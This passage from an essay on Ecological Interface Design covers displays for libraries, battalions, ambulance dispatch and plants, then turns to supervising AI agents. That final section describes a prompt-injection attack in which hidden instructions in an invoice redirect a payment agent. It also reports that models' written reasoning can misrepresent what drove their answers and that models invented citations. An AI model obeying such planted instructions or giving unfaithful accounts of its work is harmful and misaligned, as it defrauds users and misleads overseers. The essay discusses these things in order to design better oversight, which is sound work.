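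Of 116 readers who took home a book with a printout of its description, 85% found that the description matched the book, and 84% were satisfied with their search. Most disagreements with the description were about the emotional experience, such as whether the book was exciting. Pejtersen's team also observed a group of teenagers on five days over five weeks and found that they preferred the system to browsing the shelves, their usual way of searching. These results suggest the system was useful, but Pejtersen gives no comparable satisfaction figure for books readers found in other ways, so it is unclear how much the system improved their choices.

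### A display for battalion commanders

A commander also has to find suitable means for a purpose, but with an opponent trying to prevent it. Bennett, Posey and Shattuck published the design of the RAPTOR display in 2008. It shows a battalion's units on a map of the terrain, above a timeline of what each should be doing. Bars show the remaining tanks, armoured vehicles, ammunition, fuel and people. Each unit's colour depends on its scarcest resource, so a unit with all its vehicles but only 69% of its fuel appears red.

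The display divides enemy vehicles into those that scouts or sensors have identified, those that planners only suspect, and those already disabled. Another graphic compares the strength of the two forces, with a bar for each and a line between the ends of the bars. It also plots the actual and planned ratios over time. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* describes this graphic as a high-level view of who is winning.

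US Army doctrine calls for a ratio of at least three to one when attacking a defended position. If the battalion's strength equals 36 tanks and the enemy has the equivalent of eight identified tanks and four suspected ones, the ratio is exactly three to one. It rises to 4.5 to one if the suspected tanks don't exist, and falls to 1.8 to one if eight tanks beyond those twelve are hidden in a valley. The graphic is as clear as a mass balance, but it depends partly on guesses about an enemy who is trying to mislead the commander.

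Hall compared the display with an experimental version of an existing army system, assigning eight experienced officers to each. Each officer commanded a simulated desert attack and a raid on a town, each lasting 25 minutes. The simulation stopped three times in each scenario for a 22-item status report.

| Average result | RAPTOR | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Status items correct, out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
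| Time to report status | 198 s | 363 s |
| Critical questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to answer a critical question | 38 s | 108 s |
| Workload, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times officers consulted their written orders | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| Time to choose a course of action | 81 s | 94 s |

All these differences except the last were statistically significant. Officers using the existing system also greatly overestimated the accuracy of their reports. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (Hall, Shattuck and Bennett, 2012) likewise reports an advantage on six of seven measures.

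The differences are large, but the existing system presented most data as text reports, and officers had to add up the figures themselves. RAPTOR showed many of the totals directly. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that officers benefit from having this information combined for them, but weaker evidence that they need these particular graphics.

RAPTOR did not lead to better decisions either. Everyone in both groups chose the right course of action, probably because the orders listed three options and the conditions for choosing each one. The orders also described the enemy's most dangerous plan, which the simulated enemy then followed. Officers in the test understood the state of the battle better with RAPTOR, but the test did not show whether it would help them deal with an enemy whose intentions nobody had foreseen.

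### A fault or a changed mind?

If the water balance in DURESS stays wrong, something in the plant or its instruments must differ from the designers' description. This inference is less secure when people set the constraints. Suppose RAPTOR shows that a company has stopped two kilometres short of its planned position. Its vehicles may have broken down, or its commander may have decided, perhaps rightly, that this was a better place to stop. The gap between plan and position looks the same in both cases.

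People may also disagree about a constraint or conceal it. If doctors want faster treatment and administrators want lower costs, a display with one fixed spending limit favours the administrators' goal. Staff may pursue goals they would not admit to an analyst, and an enemy will hide its goals.

One reply is that many constraints in these domains remain firm. A company with fuel for 40 kilometres can't reach an objective 50 kilometres away, whatever its commander wants. Designers can show such limits as fixed and let people revise the negotiable ones. RAPTOR already does some of this by letting a commander drag a coordination point to a new place or time and showing the new plan on other units' screens.

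A departure from the plan can also be worth showing even if the display can't explain it, because the commander can call the company and ask. This works if departures are rare, but if people change their minds constantly, supervisors will get as many pointless warnings as anesthetists get from their alarms. Ecological displays still have a use under these replies, but part of the original argument is lost, because a broken constraint is a reliable sign of an unforeseen fault only if people couldn't have decided to break it.

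### Sending ambulances to a train crash

Wong found a more basic difficulty in ambulance dispatch. His hierarchy listed the processes of taking calls, planning, dispatching and coordinating below the purpose and priorities. The lower levels divided these processes into smaller functions, then listed jobs, available ambulances, stations and a map. When Wong tried to use the hierarchy to plan a response to a major incident, it gave very little guidance on which ambulances to send.

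Wong explained that a plant operator controls fixed equipment and looks for the part that has failed, whereas a dispatcher controls vehicles that move in response to events outside the dispatch system. A train crash can happen without anything in that system being broken, so in this respect it resembles a sudden rise in demand for water in DURESS more than a leak. Wong concluded that dispatchers and commanders need a map showing where each unit is, what it is doing and how the terrain limits its movement. He considered adding all 42 ambulances to the bottom of the hierarchy, but doubted that this would help a dispatcher choose between them.

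Wong asked whether he had drawn the hierarchy incorrectly. He arguably had, because taking calls and planning are the dispatcher's tasks, which a work domain model should leave out. A model of the domain would contain patients, ambulances, roads and hospitals, and its second level could compare each district's need for ambulances with its supply.

Suppose a crash requires ten ambulances. At an average of 60 kilometres an hour, one 15 kilometres away will take 15 minutes to arrive. A display based on this model could show how soon each free ambulance would arrive and which districts would have none left. The dispatcher would still have to judge how badly people were hurt and how much risk to accept elsewhere.

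RAPTOR offers some support for this reply, since it combines the kind of map Wong wanted with a view of each unit's resources. But Hall's hierarchy also includes the commander's tasks, such as making decisions and issuing orders. The most useful graphics came from the levels that describe resources, equipment and terrain. A designer can apparently include tasks in the model and still produce a good display, as long as the model also describes what the person is trying to control.

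*Situation awareness in emergency medical dispatch*, a later study based on work between 2000 and 2004, used observation and interviews to identify what dispatchers need to be aware of in each part of their work. Studying users this way can help a designer decide what to make prominent, but it doesn't replace a model of the ambulances and the demand for them.

### A neglected part of the range

In a 2019 review, Bennett and Flach found that researchers had "by and large" ignored domains driven by people's intentions. Their example was information retrieval, the subject of the Book House three decades earlier. Most of the successful displays they reviewed were for domains governed by physical law.

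Researchers who moved away from process plants often chose domains with an opponent. Bennett (2014) discusses command posts and the defence of computer networks in *Ecological interface design: Military C2 and computer network defense*. Fay's doctoral thesis applies EID to the displays that submarine crews use to interpret sonar and work out how a target is moving. The target's captain may be trying to hide, but sound and ships still obey physical laws, so the designer has firmer constraints to work with than in a library or a company.

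## What the comparisons show across fields, and what weakens them

In the same 2019 review, Bennett and Flach concluded that EID had been "remarkably successful" in domains governed by physical law, such as process control. They also noted that few researchers had studied non-visual displays. In his own review, *Ecological Interface Design: Progress and Challenges* (2002), Vicente found that people solved problems better with ecological displays than with the designs then common in industry, but that nobody had yet tested an ecological display with professional operators on a full-fidelity simulator. Jamieson's petrochemical trial and the Halden trial by Lau and colleagues later did so.

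All three reviewers had helped develop the method, so they had a stake in the result. The clinical reviews, which covered many kinds of graphical displays, found less consistent benefits.

### A test on a computer network

*Ecological interface design and computer network management* (Duez and Vicente, 2005) tested the method outside process control. Participants had to detect and diagnose faults in real time in a simulation of the University of Toronto's 220-node campus network. One group used a P interface based on existing practice, and the other used a P+F interface.

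A network has something like a mass balance. If 100 megabits a second enter a switch, 80 leave, and the queue inside is not growing, the switch must be discarding the other 20. This cue is less reliable than the balance of a reservoir, because a switch may copy one message to many recipients, and then more data leaves than entered even though nothing is wrong.

Networks also change more than process plants do. DURESS always has two reservoirs, but people keep adding, removing and reconnecting devices on a campus network, so a designer can't rely on one fixed picture of it.

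People using the P+F display detected faults faster overall. When faults were more frequent, they also detected a larger share and diagnosed them more accurately. This is encouraging, because operators have the least time to combine readings mentally when they face many faults. But the P group didn't have the functional information, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the graphics mattered or only the added information did.

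### More information, better graphics or both?

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente observed that most researchers had asked whether ecological displays outperform traditional ones, but few had asked why. These examples from several fields show that the usual comparison makes the reason hard to determine.

| Ecological display | What the other group had | What only the ecological display showed |
|---|---|---|
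| DURESS | Mimic display | Balances of mass and energy |
| Campus network | Display based on existing practice | Functional information |
| Water level at Leningrad | Conventional panels | Balance, forecast and time left to act |
| Energy during approach | Tunnel display with target speeds | Energy angle and energy track |
| Flight through mountains | Commands to escape | Limits on the aircraft's climb |
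| Army battalion | Mostly text reports | Many totals already added up |
| Cruise control | No display | Everything |
| Blood circulation | The same values as numbers | Only the graphical form |

Both groups had the same values only in the last comparison, where the graphic clearly helped in one of two scenarios. In the other comparisons, a list of the extra numbers might have produced some of the benefit.

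Two power-plant experiments, which Bijsterbosch and colleagues summarise, better separate the effect of adding information from the effect of showing how it fits together. Ham and Yoon compared three displays for the secondary cooling system of a pressurized water reactor. The first showed the equipment and the processes it carries out. The second added the level of abstract function, and the third also drew the means-ends links between levels. People worked more efficiently with the second display than with the first, especially in mentally demanding situations, and performance improved significantly again with the third.

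Burns varied how close related information was in space and time on displays for a simulated coal-fired plant with 402 variables. People detected faults sooner when related items were near each other on the screen, and diagnosed them better when the items were also close in time. This is good evidence for integrating a display, but it supports Wickens's proximity principle about as well as it supports EID.

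Both the information and its form therefore seem to contribute. The extra information probably matters most when people can't easily work it out themselves, as with a battalion's fuel but not the heater settings in DURESS.

A display can also contain more information either because the plant has more sensors or because a computer has combined readings from existing sensors. For a plant owner, these are separate purchases. *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) examines the case where both displays have equivalent sensors, which is the relevant comparison for a plant whose instruments are already in place. If only the ecological display gets additional sensors, the experiment measures the value of the display and the sensors together.

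### Small trials of home-made displays

Many of these experiments had eight people per group or fewer. Suppose an ecological display improves performance by half a standard deviation, a worthwhile gain. An experiment with eight people per group has only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The observed difference must reach about 1.07 standard deviations to be significant, so any experiment that finds a significant benefit will report more than twice the true effect. If journals publish successes more readily than failures, readers of the literature will see a large and consistent benefit when the real one is modest.

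The people who designed the ecological display usually ran the trial too, and often chose or built the display they compared it with. This matters even if they were honest, because a designer who has spent a year on one display and a week on the other will probably have made the first one better, whatever design method was used. It would be fairer to give the conventional display to a separate team that wants it to win.

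The effect of short training is harder to predict. Training ranged from less than an hour in most clinical trials to six months in one DURESS study. Brief training probably makes an ecological display look worse when the participants are professionals who already know the conventional one. When the participants are students new to both displays, a benefit found after brief training may disappear once those using the conventional display have learned its patterns.

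The choice of faults is a more serious problem because the method is meant to help with unanticipated events. An experimenter can surprise the participants but can't present a fault that nobody has thought of. If the same team analysed the work domain and wrote the scenarios, the faults are likely to break constraints that the display shows. A leak in DURESS is easy to see in the water graphic, whereas heat escaping through damaged insulation would be a harder test. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking outsiders who haven't seen the display to pick faults from incident reports.

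Field trials would remove several of these doubts, but they are rare, and so are serious unforeseen events. Suppose each of 100 plants has one such event every ten years, and half the plants install ecological displays. In a year, each half will have about five events. If the displays cut the share that end badly from 40% to 20%, there would be about two bad outcomes without them and one with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Field trials are better for finding out whether operators keep using a display, whether it slows routine work and how often its sensors mislead them.

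### When a sensor is wrong

In most of these trials the sensors worked perfectly. In a real plant, a bad reading can look exactly like a broken constraint.

Suppose reservoir 1 of DURESS takes in 6 litres a minute and delivers 6, and its level is steady. The inflow meter then drifts and reads 8. The line on the water graphic now leans to the right, as it would if the reservoir were filling, but the level doesn't move. The water graphic would look the same if the true inflow were 8 and a leak were taking 2.

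The computer also uses the inflow to calculate the energy balance, so one faulty meter corrupts two graphics. This is confusing, but it gives the operator a way to tell the two faults apart. Measure energy in litres multiplied by degrees, with incoming water at 10 °C and the reservoir steady at 40 °C:

- With the faulty meter, the heater supplies 180 units a minute. The display shows 80 + 180 = 260 units entering and 240 leaving, so 20 are missing.
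- With the leak, the heater has to supply 240 units a minute to hold the temperature. The display shows 80 + 240 = 320 units entering and 240 leaving, so 80 are missing.

In both cases 2 litres a minute are missing. Dividing the missing energy by the missing water gives 10 degrees for the faulty meter, which is the temperature of water that never arrived, and 40 degrees for the leak, which is the temperature of water that escaped from the tank. Few operators would do this calculation under pressure, but they might notice that the heater is working harder than usual in only one case.

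Bijsterbosch and colleagues describe the arguments for and against relying on ecological displays when sensors fail. An ecological display shows constraints at several levels, so a bad reading may corrupt one level but leave another correct, and the mismatch can reveal the faulty sensor. But the graphics make the displayed state so easy to see that operators may mistake it for the real one. Control theorists worry that people will overlook faulty sensors and would rather have a computer diagnose them. Proponents of EID reply that the computer's reference model may not cover unforeseen failures.

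Balances are also sensitive to ordinary noise, since they depend on differences between readings. If the errors of the two flowmeters are independent, with standard deviations σ_in and σ_out, the error in the difference between inflow and outflow has a standard deviation of

σ = √(σ_in² + σ_out²)

With flows of 6 litres a minute and errors of 2% on each meter, σ is about 0.17 litres a minute, so a leak of 2 litres a minute stands out. With flows of 60 litres a minute and the same percentage error, σ is about 1.7 litres a minute, and the same leak could easily be mistaken for noise. An operator can average out noise by watching for longer, but this doesn't correct a meter that always reads high.

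Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested sensor problems on a simulated pasteurization plant. He varied whether the ecological display used dedicated sensors or measurements taken elsewhere in the plant. For example, the only thermometer might be at the far end of a pipe leading from a heater. The display can estimate the temperature at the heater, but if the pipe loses heat, a working heater will look weak on the display.

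Sensor failures did not harm steady-state control with either the ecological display or a mimic display. Showing higher-order information, such as balances, seemed to help people diagnose problems when the information came from dedicated sensors, but diagnosis suffered when it came from distant ones. People using the ecological display still detected problems better than those using the mimic display and reasoned better about them in general terms, but they named the exact fault less accurately. Averaged over the conditions, neither display was better for diagnosis or control. Reising suggested adding a formal analysis of operators' activities to the design process, which fits what Jamieson later found with petrochemical operators.

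In a 2004 paper, Reising and Sanderson compared the ecological and mimic displays with a full set of instruments and with a bare minimum. The ecological display with full instruments produced the best diagnosis. With minimal instruments, performance fell much further with the ecological display than with the mimic display, and ended up slightly but not significantly worse. Installing ecological graphics without the sensors to support them may therefore bring little or no benefit. Reising had also extended the abstraction hierarchy to indicate which instruments a display needs, so that designers can specify them before the plant is built.

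Sensor noise seems to do less damage than missing sensors. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in selected low-level sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the two-reservoir plant. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. They also had fewer and shorter oscillations around the targets.

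This result shows that a little noise need not make the graphics useless, at least in a small simulated plant. It is weaker evidence about data that are consistently wrong but plausible, like the false aircraft position in the Delft air traffic experiment.

### Crowded screens and a misleading name

Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek discuss reliance on sensors as one concern about EID in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*. Another common complaint is that the displays are too complicated to read. In the air traffic diagram, for example, one aircraft's wedge can hide another's. If two aircraft with the same velocity lie in the same direction, one 15 nautical miles away and the other 50, the nearer one's wedge is about 39 degrees wide and the further one's is about 11, so the narrow wedge disappears inside the wide one. Bijsterbosch and colleagues had to warn participants about such overlaps in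 training. They also cite an earlier study in which novices found the diagram useful but experienced controllers were more sceptical, and report that pilots with the ecological terrain display had a higher workload.

The reply, based on the Law of Requisite Variety, is that a display that makes complicated traffic look simple leaves the controller to deal with whatever it omits. That justifies keeping the information, but not showing it all at once or drawing it badly. For example, highlighting the aircraft that causes a chosen wedge makes the diagram easier to use without removing any constraints.

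In Flach's view, EID is a process of exploring a work domain to find representations that help people think productively about it, though people tend to think of it as a style, with funnels, polygons and slanting lines. He often hears the question that gives his post its title, *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, and calls it impossible to answer. He shows four displays, for DURESS, an aircraft's approach, heart disease and an army battalion, which look nothing alike. All four let people see both the details and the larger relations, and try out an action on the screen before committing to it.

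This reply clears up the confusion about style but makes the method harder to test. If EID is a process, a good result for one display may be due to a talented designer, and a defender can blame a bad result on a poor analysis. McIlroy and Stanton also found that designers who cite EID do not all follow the same process. A direct test would give several teams the same plant and budget, ask half of them to follow EID and half to follow another method, and have outsiders compare the displays on faults that no team had seen.

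Borst and his co-authors would rather do without the label "ecological", which they expect to become redundant as designers in general begin to focus on supporting productive thinking.

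## Supervising opaque AI

Vicente and Rasmussen, writing about industrial plants in 1992, described the main obstacle to using EID with modern AI. EID requires an abstraction hierarchy, and designers can build one only to the extent that they understand the constraints that govern the system.

The AI of that period was easier to supervise. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a program by Davis that found faults in digital circuits by comparing the values a circuit produced with those a healthy circuit should produce. The program's designers had supplied its knowledge of how the circuit should behave. Nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model should work internally. These models, trained on huge amounts of text, now run AI agents that use email, databases and other software to carry out whole tasks.

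### What developers know about a learned model

Engineers choose every pump in a plant for a purpose and know the physics of water and heat, so they can say where the water should go. A reading that differs from their description points to a fault. Vicente and Rasmussen call such constraints "rules of rightness".

The developers of a language model know what they want it to do, what arithmetic each layer performs and which chips it runs on. This knowledge would fill the top and bottom of an abstraction hierarchy but leave most of the middle empty. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does better on its examples, and nobody assigns a function to any of those numbers. Developers can't generally say which numbers help the model compare two prices, or what values they should produce when the comparison is right. Checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal mistakes, because the model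 performs it just as exactly when the answer is wrong.

But Vicente and Rasmussen also wrote that it doesn't matter in principle what the constraints are, as long as designers can describe and draw them. Researchers have therefore looked for usable constraints outside the model, in the agent's plans and tools, and in explanations of the model's outputs.

### Checking what the AI does to the world

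The most direct approach is to display the constraints of the world in which the AI acts, as the solution space diagram does for air traffic advice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a simple display of this kind for the AI agent Mallard. Controllers would see every aircraft's planned path, the points at which the agent would issue instructions, and any conflicts. They could check that the aircraft stay far enough apart without examining how the agent chose its strategy. The developers have built prototypes but have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

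Office work has fewer firm constraints than air traffic, but paying invoices is one of the better cases. Suppose an AI agent reads a company's invoices, looks up the orders and sends the money. Staff place the orders and record the deliveries. For each supplier,

owed at the end = owed at the start + value of goods delivered − payments

The company orders 100 chairs at €80 each, but only 90 arrive, so it owes €7,200. The supplier bills for all 100, and the agent pays €8,000. A designer could show this with the funnel graphic from DURESS, using the top bar for the value of deliveries and the bottom bar for payments. The bottom bar would be longer by €800, and the line joining the bars would lean. The supervisor could see the overpayment without knowing whether the agent misread the delivery record, never opened it, or followed an odd pattern learned in training.

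Other records would not reveal the mistake. The invoice and the bank statement both show €8,000. The furniture budget has fallen from €20,000 to €12,000, which matches the money that left the bank.

The display needs a separate balance for each supplier, because an €800 overpayment to one and an €800 underpayment to another would cancel out in the total. The delivery figures also have to come from the warehouse, because if the agent filled in the delivery record from the invoice, the record would show 100 chairs and the bars would match however many had arrived.

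A program could make the same comparison and block any payment that exceeds the value of the goods delivered, which would be enough for many companies. A display is more useful when a mismatch may be legitimate. For example, the program would block a €3,000 deposit on a machine that hasn't arrived, but a supervisor who saw the gap could check the contract.

### When everything balances

Now suppose the supplier delivers another 50 chairs, worth €4,000. A criminal sends the agent a matching invoice with a different bank account number, and the agent pays it. The company has received €4,000 of chairs and paid €4,000, and the budget has fallen by the same amount. Every balance on the display is correct, but the supplier has not been paid.

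The supplier's statement would expose the fraud, because it would still list €4,000 as unpaid, but it might not arrive for weeks. The designer could also add a constraint that payments go only to accounts that staff have confirmed by phone, but would probably do so only after thinking of this kind of fraud. EID is meant to help with events that nobody thought of, but it does so only when the event breaks a constraint already on the screen. If the company never needed the 50 chairs, even the supplier's statement would look right.

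Open-ended writing and research have far fewer constraints to display. Suppose the company asks an agent whether to open a shop in Warsaw, and the agent returns a 30-page report with 120 references. A supervisor can check that the tables add up and that the references exist. Both checks are worth doing. When Simões-Marques used several language models to explore the literature for *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (2026), the models invented authors and titles, cited papers that didn't exist and attributed real ideas to the wrong papers.

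A reader can catch an invented title by checking a library catalogue, but has to read the paper to find a misattributed idea. Even if all 120 references are accurate, the report may omit the one study with evidence against its recommendation. Whether that recommendation is sound doesn't depend on any two quantities in the report being equal.

Software is somewhere in between, because a program has to run and pass its tests but can still fail in a case that no test covers. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) recommended EID for AI programming tools, which at the time mostly suggested pieces of code for a programmer to accept or reject. It proposed interfaces that show how a suggestion would affect the rest of the program and that offer suggestions at several levels, from an outline to finished code.

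This fits the original method well. But Simkute and colleagues also took EID to mean that an AI system should behave as its users expect and prefer, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen wanted the display to follow the domain even when users' beliefs were wrong. Simkute and colleagues cite benefits of EID from aviation, medicine and driving, and did not test an ecological display with generative AI.

### Drawing the agent itself

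Simões-Marques proposes modelling the AI agent as a work domain. An agent may make hundreds of decisions before it presents a result, and meanwhile the user may see only a message that it is "processing". Simões-Marques would replace this with a live map of the agent's work at four levels. For the invoice agent, these might be:

- Functional purpose: the user's intention, which is to pay suppliers what the company owes.
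- Abstract function: the agent's plan and the logic behind it.
- Generalized function: the tools it uses, such as email and the bank's payment system.
- Physical form: the data and code that carry out each step.

The agent would also have to stop at "semantic checkpoints" and present its sub-goals for approval before acting on them. This might help against an attack that Simões-Marques describes, in which someone hides instructions in a document and the agent treats them as a valid part of its task. If an invoice contained a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the supervisor might notice that step on the map and block it.

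The levels of this map rest on different kinds of evidence. The user states the purpose, and ordinary software can log every tool use and payment. The plan and its logic are harder to verify if they come from the model's own description, yet Simões-Marques relies on this level to help people judge how far to trust the agent.

The plan is also one way of doing the work rather than a constraint on it, so the map is closer to a task breakdown than to a model of a work domain. At the same level, the model of DURESS has the laws of conservation of mass and energy, which hold whatever the operator plans to do.

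Developers do know the limits they have built around the model, such as which records the agent can change and how much it can pay without approval. Naikar would allow these limits in a work domain model because they are lasting properties of a control system. If the payment limit is €10,000, a display could show three payments of €9,000 to the same supplier in one day. This hierarchy would be more modest than the one Simões-Marques describes, but its designer would know that the constraints were real.

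Simões-Marques also calls displaying uncertainty a core component of EID, although it does not appear in any of the three original principles. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no prototype or trial.

### Why a stated reason is not a sensor reading

Some products already show users part of what Simões-Marques recommends. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) identifies "visible thoughts, plans, and actions" as a common pattern in agent interfaces, and gives examples of interfaces that let users edit a plan before the agent carries it out. A supervisor could easily mistake the displayed thoughts for direct measurements of the model's internal processing.

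Engineers know how temperature produces a reading on a thermometer, and they can check that reading against a second thermometer. A model's account of its reasoning, however, is more output from the same opaque system that produced the answer. It may describe what led to the answer, or it may only be a plausible story. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that the reasoning language models write out can systematically misrepresent what drove their answers.

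Suppose the invoice agent writes that it paid €8,000 because all 100 chairs had arrived. Developers can test this explanation by running the agent on copies of the case with the delivery record changed to 90 chairs or 10. If it still pays €8,000 in every copy, the delivery record probably had little effect on the payment.

An agent's stated reasons are still worth reading. If the agent writes that it couldn't open the delivery record and assumed everything had arrived, the supervisor knows to check the deliveries. But if the agent doesn't mention such a problem, that is poor evidence that it checked the record.

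Lehle and Kaesmayr therefore recommend recording what an agent did, with which inputs and under which human-written rules. Their design keeps the rules and reference material in files that the agent can read but not change. They developed it for researchers who use AI to sort texts into categories, but it would also suit the invoice agent. If the bank could have paid only accounts on a read-only list, it would have refused to pay the criminal's invoice. They prefer such fixed safeguards to relying on live monitoring, because people watch automation less closely as it becomes more reliable. Their proposal is also untested.

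### Adding explanations from interpretability methods

Interpretability methods analyse how a model arrives at its outputs, so they don't depend on the model's explanations of itself. Obolonkova's (2025) master's thesis at Auckland University of Technology, *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, combines one of these methods with an ecological display. The AI is a version of BERT that Obolonkova trained to predict people's occupations from text. BERT is a language model much smaller than those behind today's agents.

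The method, called SHAP, estimates how much each part of the text raised or lowered the model's score for an occupation. Suppose the average score for "surgeon" is 0.05. In one text, the word "hospital" adds 0.45, "operating" adds 0.30 and "she" subtracts 0.10, for a final score of

0.05 + 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.70

SHAP divides the score among the words so that their contributions add up to it. This resembles the balance of a reservoir, but it can't reveal a wrong prediction, because the contributions would still add up if the person were actually a nurse. If they didn't add up, that would indicate an error in the explanation, not in the prediction.

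The entry for "she" is still informative, because most people would agree that a person's sex should not affect the prediction. This constraint comes from people's values, not the model. Developers can also test whether the model meets it without looking inside, by changing "she" to "he" and running the text again. SHAP is useful here mainly for showing them which words to try.

Obolonkova's abstraction hierarchy links details such as these contributions to broader aims such as fairness. The Risk Mapper dashboard shows imbalances between men and women in the data or in prediction accuracy. It also shows occupations that score poorly on "explanation contrastivity", a measure based on the idea that a good explanation shows why the model gave one answer and not another. A reviewer can look at a whole group or at a single prediction.

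The thesis describes training the model, analysing the work of the people who develop and evaluate it, and designing the dashboard. It shows that a designer can connect the two approaches, but it does not show that reviewers catch more unfair predictions with the dashboard than with a table of the same figures. The approach would also be harder to apply to an agent. The classifier chooses from a fixed list of occupations, and its developers know the right answers for their test data. An agent that writes a market report has no fixed list of possible answers, and there is no agreed right answer to check its report against.

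### What recent studies of oversight have measured

Supervising an AI agent has much in common with running an automated plant. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) bases its framework for overseeing coding agents on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control. In that account, people plan, instruct the automation, monitor it, intervene and learn from the result. However, the recent studies of oversight interfaces mostly don't measure whether people catch the AI's errors.

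*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for following several long-running agents at once. In a controlled study, it cut by 38% the time people took to find key elements in the records of an agent's work (p = 0.023). That would help a supervisor find the record of a payment sooner, but they would still have to work out whether the payment was right.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer, and found this inefficient and frustrating. Later they suggested concentrating on extreme marks, unusual answers and students who were about to fail.

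When participants designed their own interfaces, they asked for ways to sort and group the answers, the AI's confidence in its marks, and some view of how it had reached them. Two groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject button for each answer, and one participant described slipping back into the old habit of grading. The researchers recorded how participants approached the task and felt about it, but not how many wrong marks participants found. Equivalent answers should receive equal marks, and an ecological display could use this constraint by placing similar answers side by side, where an inconsistent mark would stand out whatever its cause.

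*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on anything it should have done differently. The researchers used workshops, weekly meetings and questionnaires to find out what the work was like.

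Tutors found it manageable but repetitive, and they doubted that their comments made any difference. In week 9 the researchers gave them a new interface. Tutors valued being able to choose which conversations to review and to share interesting ones with each other, but they still doubted that their comments mattered, with some reason, because the comments led to only one change in the assistant's instructions during the study. By contrast, an operator who opens a valve in DURESS sees the flow change within seconds. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for the lack of a link between what overseers do and how the system behaves.

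They also warn that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. Simões-Marques's checkpoints could easily become routine. If the invoice agent asked for approval 300 times a day and each request took half a minute, the supervisor would spend two and a half hours a day approving plans that nearly all looked the same.

### The nearest controlled comparison

No known controlled comparison tests whether an ecological display helps people supervise an agent built on a language model. The closest test involving machine learning is the MAHALO trial in air traffic control, which presented advice either as a plain line or with a solution space diagram. Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed data from 32 controllers in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

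The trial comes close to testing an ecological display against a conventional one. According to CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, the type of display had no strong effect on controllers' responses. The researchers measured whether controllers accepted or changed the advice, how much they agreed with it, how well they felt they understood it, their workload and their response time. They did not measure how often controllers caught bad advice.

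The lack of a strong effect is therefore hard to interpret. Controllers also saw the same two conflicts nine times each, so they may have relied less on the display over time. Not all the advice came from machine learning. The researchers had too little data to train an adequate model of each controller, so they built the personalised advice from patterns they found in that controller's earlier decisions.

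A trial with the invoice agent could measure error detection directly. Some accountants would see the balances as graphics and others would see the same figures in a table. The researchers would plant errors in the payments, and some of these should leave every balance intact, as the changed bank account does. Accountants with the graphics might catch fewer of those errors if they took matching bars as a sign that nothing was wrong.
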